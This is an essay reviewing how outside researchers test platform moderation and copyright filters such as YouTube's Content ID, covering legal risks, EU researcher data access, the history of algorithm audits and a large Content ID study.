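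X sued over the report in several countries. Media Matters won a US injunction against the foreign cases by relying on a clause in X's terms that specifies where disputes must be heard. The Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction in December 2025. MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025) explains that Media Matters had waived any right to use the clause by litigating in Ireland for more than a year without mentioning it. A small research group could run out of money long before any court decided whether its test was lawful.

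Researchers facing a contract claim might argue that federal copyright law overrides terms that ban all copying of platform data, because such terms give a platform control that copyright law denies it. This argument could protect someone who copies public posts, but it would do little for someone who posts misleading material after promising not to.

### Data access in the European Union

European law has gone further, though mainly on access to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under paragraph 12, they must give qualifying researchers access to data that is public on their services. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data through a separate procedure. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for this procedure in July 2025, and they took effect that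 October. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and need it to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or threats to free expression.

The right partly restores access that researchers had lost. The Open Data Institute recalls that platforms once gave academics broad access to data and withdrew it as the data became more valuable. It adds that Britain and Switzerland have signalled similar laws. But *Enabling Research with Publicly Accessible Platform Data* (Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger, 2024) reported serious concerns about compliance with the existing right, and a researcher in Tech Policy Press' *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data* said that things "do not work as we would want them to work".

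The Commission has begun to enforce the right. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and objected that X's terms barred even eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. European law can therefore override a platform's terms when an eligible researcher collects public data.

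Article 40 gives nobody permission to open a fake account, upload a test clip or send a false complaint. It covers data that a platform already has, while an experiment creates new data. For upload filters, records of blocked uploads could reveal far more decisions than a handful of test files, but researchers would still have to work out which of the blocked files were lawful. Article 40 also doesn't cover smaller hosts, which would exclude many sites like those in the Israeli test. Iramina, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Paving the Way for the Right to Research Platform Data*, therefore propose legal immunity, in appropriate circumstances, for researchers whose access to data the EU rules do not strictly cover.

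### What a safe harbour would need to cover

Perel and Elkin-Koren defend tinkering by comparing it with reverse engineering. American trade secret law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to learn how it works, even if the manufacturer regards that knowledge as secret. The comparison is persuasive against a charge of stealing secrets, because a tester only observes what a platform does with the tester's own files. It is weaker on the other points, because a tester uses another company's computers and staff, unlike someone who dismantles a toaster at home. Perel and Elkin-Koren also borrow the computer scientist Edward Felten's "freedom to tinker", but Felten was writing about devices that people own.

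The Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to create a safe harbour by changing its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and use test accounts, subject to privacy protections. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out in *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform* that the problem extended to every website, since breaking any site's terms could at the time count as a federal crime. *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* have since removed much of that danger. Legislation would still be safer than a company's voluntary promise, which would leave testers dependent on the company they were examining.

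Such a law would now need to focus on breach of contract, knowingly false notices and the use of copyrighted test files without consent, which the court rulings have largely not affected. It could excuse a limited number of false complaints, but only about the tester's own uploads and only if the tester told the platform soon afterwards. No other user would then lose any material, and the platform could remove the false notices from its records. If the law did not require testers to hold a university post, it would also cover the ordinary users whom Perel and Elkin-Koren hoped to involve.

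## Where does the proposal stand in the auditing of algorithms?

Outside testing predates Perel and Elkin-Koren's proposal. They borrowed the name for their method from Edward Felten and an example from a study of Chinese censorship, and by 2014 other researchers were already proposing to audit internet platforms in much the same way.

### Where the idea came from

Felten was defending people who take gadgets apart. *Freedom to Tinker* (Samuelson, 2016) quotes his definition of the freedom to tinker: "your freedom to understand, discuss, repair, and modify the technological devices you own". Samuelson's wider version fits platforms better because it covers things in which a person has "a property or other legitimate interest" and includes a right to publish what one learns. Someone whose video a filter has blocked has a fairly good claim to a legitimate interest in how the filter works. But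 Samuelson accepts limits on tinkering that harms others, which could include filing false complaints.

Nicholas Diakopoulos made a similar proposal to journalists in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), suggesting that they could investigate an algorithm by comparing its inputs with its outputs. One of the examples is YouTube's Content ID, which can flag a fair use as an infringement or let an infringement through. Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other, so the setting engineers choose favours either rights holders or uploaders. A tester needs both lawful and infringing files to see where a company has set the balance, and Perel and Elkin-Koren used both.

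The Chinese experiment was much larger than the Israeli one. In *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) studied which social media posts the censors remove. Their assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, assigning the types of post to accounts at random, according to a summary by PDEL, a research lab at the University of California San Diego. Some posts concerned events with crowds, such as demonstrations over land seizures in Fujian province, and others concerned events without crowds, such as a corruption investigation of a provincial vice governor. For each event, the assistants wrote posts supporting the government and posts attacking it.

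This design tests whether the censors were suppressing criticism or feared crowds. Suppressing criticism would have meant removing hostile posts whatever the event, while fear of crowds would have meant removing posts about demonstrations whichever side they took. The results supported the fear of crowds. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percent more likely to be censored than other posts, while criticism of the government made no significant difference, even when it named leaders.

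King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China and hired local firms to install the censorship software that existing sites used. They got the documentation and could ask customer support questions. The Israeli researchers had no such access to the software, which is one reason they could not tell an automated removal from an employee's decision.

### The Israeli experiment as an audit

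Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed a programme of "algorithm audits" of large internet platforms. Two of them, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, later became plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr*. *Auditing Algorithms* begins with SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which travel agents across the country used. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. People outside the company spotted the problem from the system's results, and the disclosure rule came afterwards, so Perel and Elkin-Koren contrast testing with disclosure more sharply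 than this history warrants.

The word "audit" here comes from social science rather than accounting. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Since the qualifications match, a difference in the replies suggests racial discrimination. The Israeli test used paired clips in the same way.

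Sandvig and colleagues distinguish five designs for auditing an algorithm. The right-hand column applies each to a copyright filter.

| Design | What the researcher does | With a copyright filter |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and examines the code | Read the rules for matching |
| Noninvasive user audit | Collects information from users about their normal use | Ask uploaders what the filter blocked |
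| Scraping audit | Sends a platform repeated automated queries | Check daily which public videos have disappeared |
| Sock puppet audit | Uses invented accounts | Post test clips from those accounts |
| Collaborative audit | Recruits real people as testers | Have volunteers post the clips |

The Israeli experiment comes closest to a sock puppet audit. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, a 2023 study of YouTube, calls this the most popular design because it gives researchers the most control and avoids the cost of recruiting participants. Such audits normally use scripts to imitate users and often vary the user's apparent identity or history. Perel and Elkin-Koren instead varied the file, and they also played the rights holder who complains about it, so they tested a legal procedure from both sides.

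By stricter standards, the experiment was barely an audit. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) uses a definition from *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) that calls for querying an algorithm "repeatedly and systematically", but the published accounts of the Israeli test describe one complaint per file. Sandvig and colleagues also expected an algorithm audit to examine a particular platform. The Israeli test instead produced percentages for a national market, much as the old housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. Legislators can use such percentages, but no single company has to explain itself because of them.

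Audit studies waste innocent people's time without their permission. Defenders of these studies admit this is an ethical problem, and researchers accept it only when the question is important enough. In 2001 a Columbia business professor researching customer service sent New York restaurants letters that falsely complained of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. False copyright complaints look uncomfortably similar, though whether platforms delete lawful speech is a much more important question than how restaurants respond to complaints.

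Sandvig and his colleagues worried mainly about discrimination, for example whether housing sites served racial minorities worse. Perel and Elkin-Koren extended auditing to private companies' enforcement of the law. According to *Facts and Where to Find Them*, researchers can study how platforms enforce copyright law more easily than how they enforce their own community guidelines, partly because public law supplies the rules. If a platform removes a test post under a private rule that outsiders barely understand, the tester cannot tell whether the removal was a mistake. The Israeli copyright experiment therefore tested a favourable case, and the method may work less well for the private rules behind nearly all the decisions in the EU's database.

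The article also added the idea that ordinary citizens could be testers, and there is some evidence that they can. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examines 15 cases in which users detected or investigated harmful behaviour in systems for tasks such as cropping images, scoring credit and translating text. The researchers looked for prominent cases, so this shows that users sometimes succeed but not how often they try and fail. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), caregivers in Kyrgyzstan asked whether YouTube steered their children towards non-Indigenous content, and researchers built automated accounts to investigate. That division of work seems more realistic than expecting a parent to design a controlled experiment.

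### The authors' later work

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the audit literature, treats audits as a diagnostic tool within a broader effort. Someone other than the auditor has to make the audited company change. Since 2017, Perel and Elkin-Koren have shifted their attention towards how to bring about that change.

*Guarding the Guardians*, which extended tinkering to government agencies, also set out regulatory steps to encourage it. An agency can pay for repeated tests and may have the power to act on the results. But it is a less neutral tester. The same chapter criticizes platforms' moderation for avoiding the constitutional separation of powers, and governments themselves ask platforms to remove material. An agency might focus on illegal posts that stay up and neglect lawful posts that are removed, so activists would still need to run their own tests.

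Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) take a different direction in *Separation of Functions for AI*. They argue that a platform's law enforcement can no longer be separated from its business, because the platform uses the same labels, data and learning software to choose advertisements and recommendations and to decide what to remove. They propose independent tools that would run on the platform's data but serve aims set by public policy. Several developers could compete to build such tools, which might reduce the bias of any one tool.

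A tester who tinkers with a platform can record that a video disappeared, but not whether a legal rule or a commercial objective was decisive. Independent public tools are a response to this limit, but platforms would have to open their data to them, and a major advantage of tinkering was that it needed no cooperation. The public tools would also make mistakes, and someone would have to test them.

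In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) concentrate on government power. They argue that US agencies cannot see how companies' systems work and cannot gather evidence reliable enough for a trial. They want the law to make companies document how they turn policy into code, and they want a technical board to prepare evidence for court. Elkin-Koren co-signed this concept paper, whose co-signers support the proposals overall but may not agree with every idea.

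The paper is only indirectly relevant to outside testing. An earlier paper from the same project, Georgetown Law's *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), includes black box testing among the technical information that regulators need from companies. Officials would do the testing, and companies would have to help them. But courts have long accepted audit studies as evidence in discrimination cases, so a citizen's careful record of a test could at least give an agency grounds to investigate.

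### A large test of Content ID

In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading music whose legal status they had established and recording whether the system flagged it. The four economists and legal scholars did on a large scale roughly what Perel and Elkin-Koren had done by hand.

A music track usually involves at least two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Content ID first compares the sound with its reference recordings and, if it finds no match, compares the melody. The researchers therefore used several groups of uploads to measure missed infringements and mistaken flags separately for each kind of right. In one group, both the composition and the recording were under copyright. Another contained old classical works whose composers' rights had expired,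 in recordings under Creative Commons licences that YouTube's policies exclude from Content ID claims. A third paired recordings in the public domain with compositions that were still protected.

Content ID usually identified the music correctly but was much less reliable about who had rights in it. It flagged about 90 percent of works from major labels but only about half of those from other labels. It also flagged nearly half of the uploads that should have received no flag, often because the rights information was incomplete or unverified. YouTube does not require rights holders to enter a copyright's expiry date, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has expired. Content ID also failed to adjust properly when a work was protected in some countries but not in others.

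A missed flag can have several causes. The software may not recognise the music, the database may contain no usable reference file, or the owner may have no access to Content ID or may choose not to enforce the right. Arnórsson and colleagues correct for the first cause with a formula:

adjusted rate = (share of flags naming the right work × share of uploads flagged) ÷ α

α is the probability that the software can detect a piece of music when the database holds a usable reference for it. The audit could not measure α, so the researchers took a range of 0.90 to 0.997 from a 2007 study in which Google engineers tested similar technology. If we assume for simplicity that every flag named the right work, correcting for an α of 0.90 raises the rate for major labels from 90 to 100 percent, so weak detection could explain all their missed flags. The rate for other labels rises only from 50 to about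 56 percent. Most of their missed flags must come from missing references, limited access or owners' choices, and the researchers cannot tell which from the uploads alone. Access is narrow. YouTube reports that 7,626 entities have it and 4,454 used it in the period covered.

The study also shows that complaints are a poor measure of errors. Users disputed only 0.51 percent of the roughly 2.5 billion claims in 2025, and 67 percent of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. Counting only successful disputes would give an error rate of about a third of one percent, while the test found a rate of nearly half in its hard cases. Neither figure is the error rate for ordinary uploads, because few users dispute claims and the researchers chose music that nobody should have claimed.

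In more than 90 percent of Content ID cases, the rights holder leaves the video online and takes the advertising revenue. The Israeli researchers checked whether a clip was still online, which would not have revealed mistaken claims of this kind. Arnórsson and his colleagues excluded fair use, so their large study does not estimate how Content ID would treat a home video like Stephanie Lenz's, the problem that first interested Perel and Elkin-Koren in copyright enforcement.

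### What outside tests miss

Such results go out of date quickly. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) reports 757.9 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2022, an annual rate of about 1.5 billion. By 2025 that rate had grown by roughly two-thirds, and the software and the rights holders' instructions may also have changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) monitors large language models repeatedly. Researchers who did the same with a copyright filter would have to keep some of the test files secret, because a company that had seen them all could fix how its filter handled those files and change nothing else.

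Companies can also adapt to being tested. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman reported that Google always placed its own health service first in searches on health-related keywords. According to Sandvig and colleagues, Google stopped after some publicity, which was a success for outside testing. Volkswagen, by contrast, built diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. A platform might likewise detect a batch of new accounts that all post the same clips and treat them differently.

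Tests run through real users' accounts are harder to spot. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes a test that ran chosen searches and videos through volunteers' own YouTube accounts to see whether their histories led them to election misinformation. But volunteers cost money to recruit, and their accounts contain private information. An upload test would also expose their accounts to penalties for infringement, a serious risk for someone who earns a living on the platform.

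Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, favours continuous observation over attempts to explain an algorithm. He builds on Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann's proposal for "observability", meaning lasting, automated access to current data on what platforms do and what results. A platform's behaviour depends on its users and staff as well as its code, and it changes as they respond to one another, so neither the code nor a single experiment captures it. This is a good criticism of the 2017 article's focus on hidden algorithms. It also matters less, on this view, that the Israeli researchers could not tell whether software or a person had removed a video, since the user loses it either way.

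Continuous data would cover kinds of material that no tester thought to try. But it could have the same gaps as the EU's database of moderation decisions, since the platform supplies it. Researchers also could not tell from the data which removed videos were lawful. Leerssen identifies further difficulties, such as deciding which posts in semi-private groups researchers may see.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits of AI systems need inside access. The Content ID study supports them when the aim is to find causes. With the reference database and its access records, an auditor could quickly find out whether a small label's song went unflagged because its owner was shut out or because the owner did not care. An auditor with inside access could also search for failures directly, while an outsider has to guess which inputs might produce them. The Regulatory Review's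 *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls for compulsory reports of harmful outcomes, ways for individuals to challenge decisions, and independent auditors with legal authority to inspect companies' models. It also warns against shifting enforcement from regulators to people who are not accountable for the results, which applies to volunteer testers too.

Inside access usually comes with conditions. The company may choose the auditor, limit what the auditor can publish or demand advance notice, and a legal right of inspection removes only some of these problems. An outsider using the ordinary upload page needs no appointment and can publish without the company's approval. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) notes that even public authorities may have only an ordinary user's view. Systems can also perform differently under official inspection than in ordinary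 use, as Volkswagen's cars did. An auditor of a copyright filter could use a few unannounced uploads to check that the system the company opened for inspection is the one the public uses.
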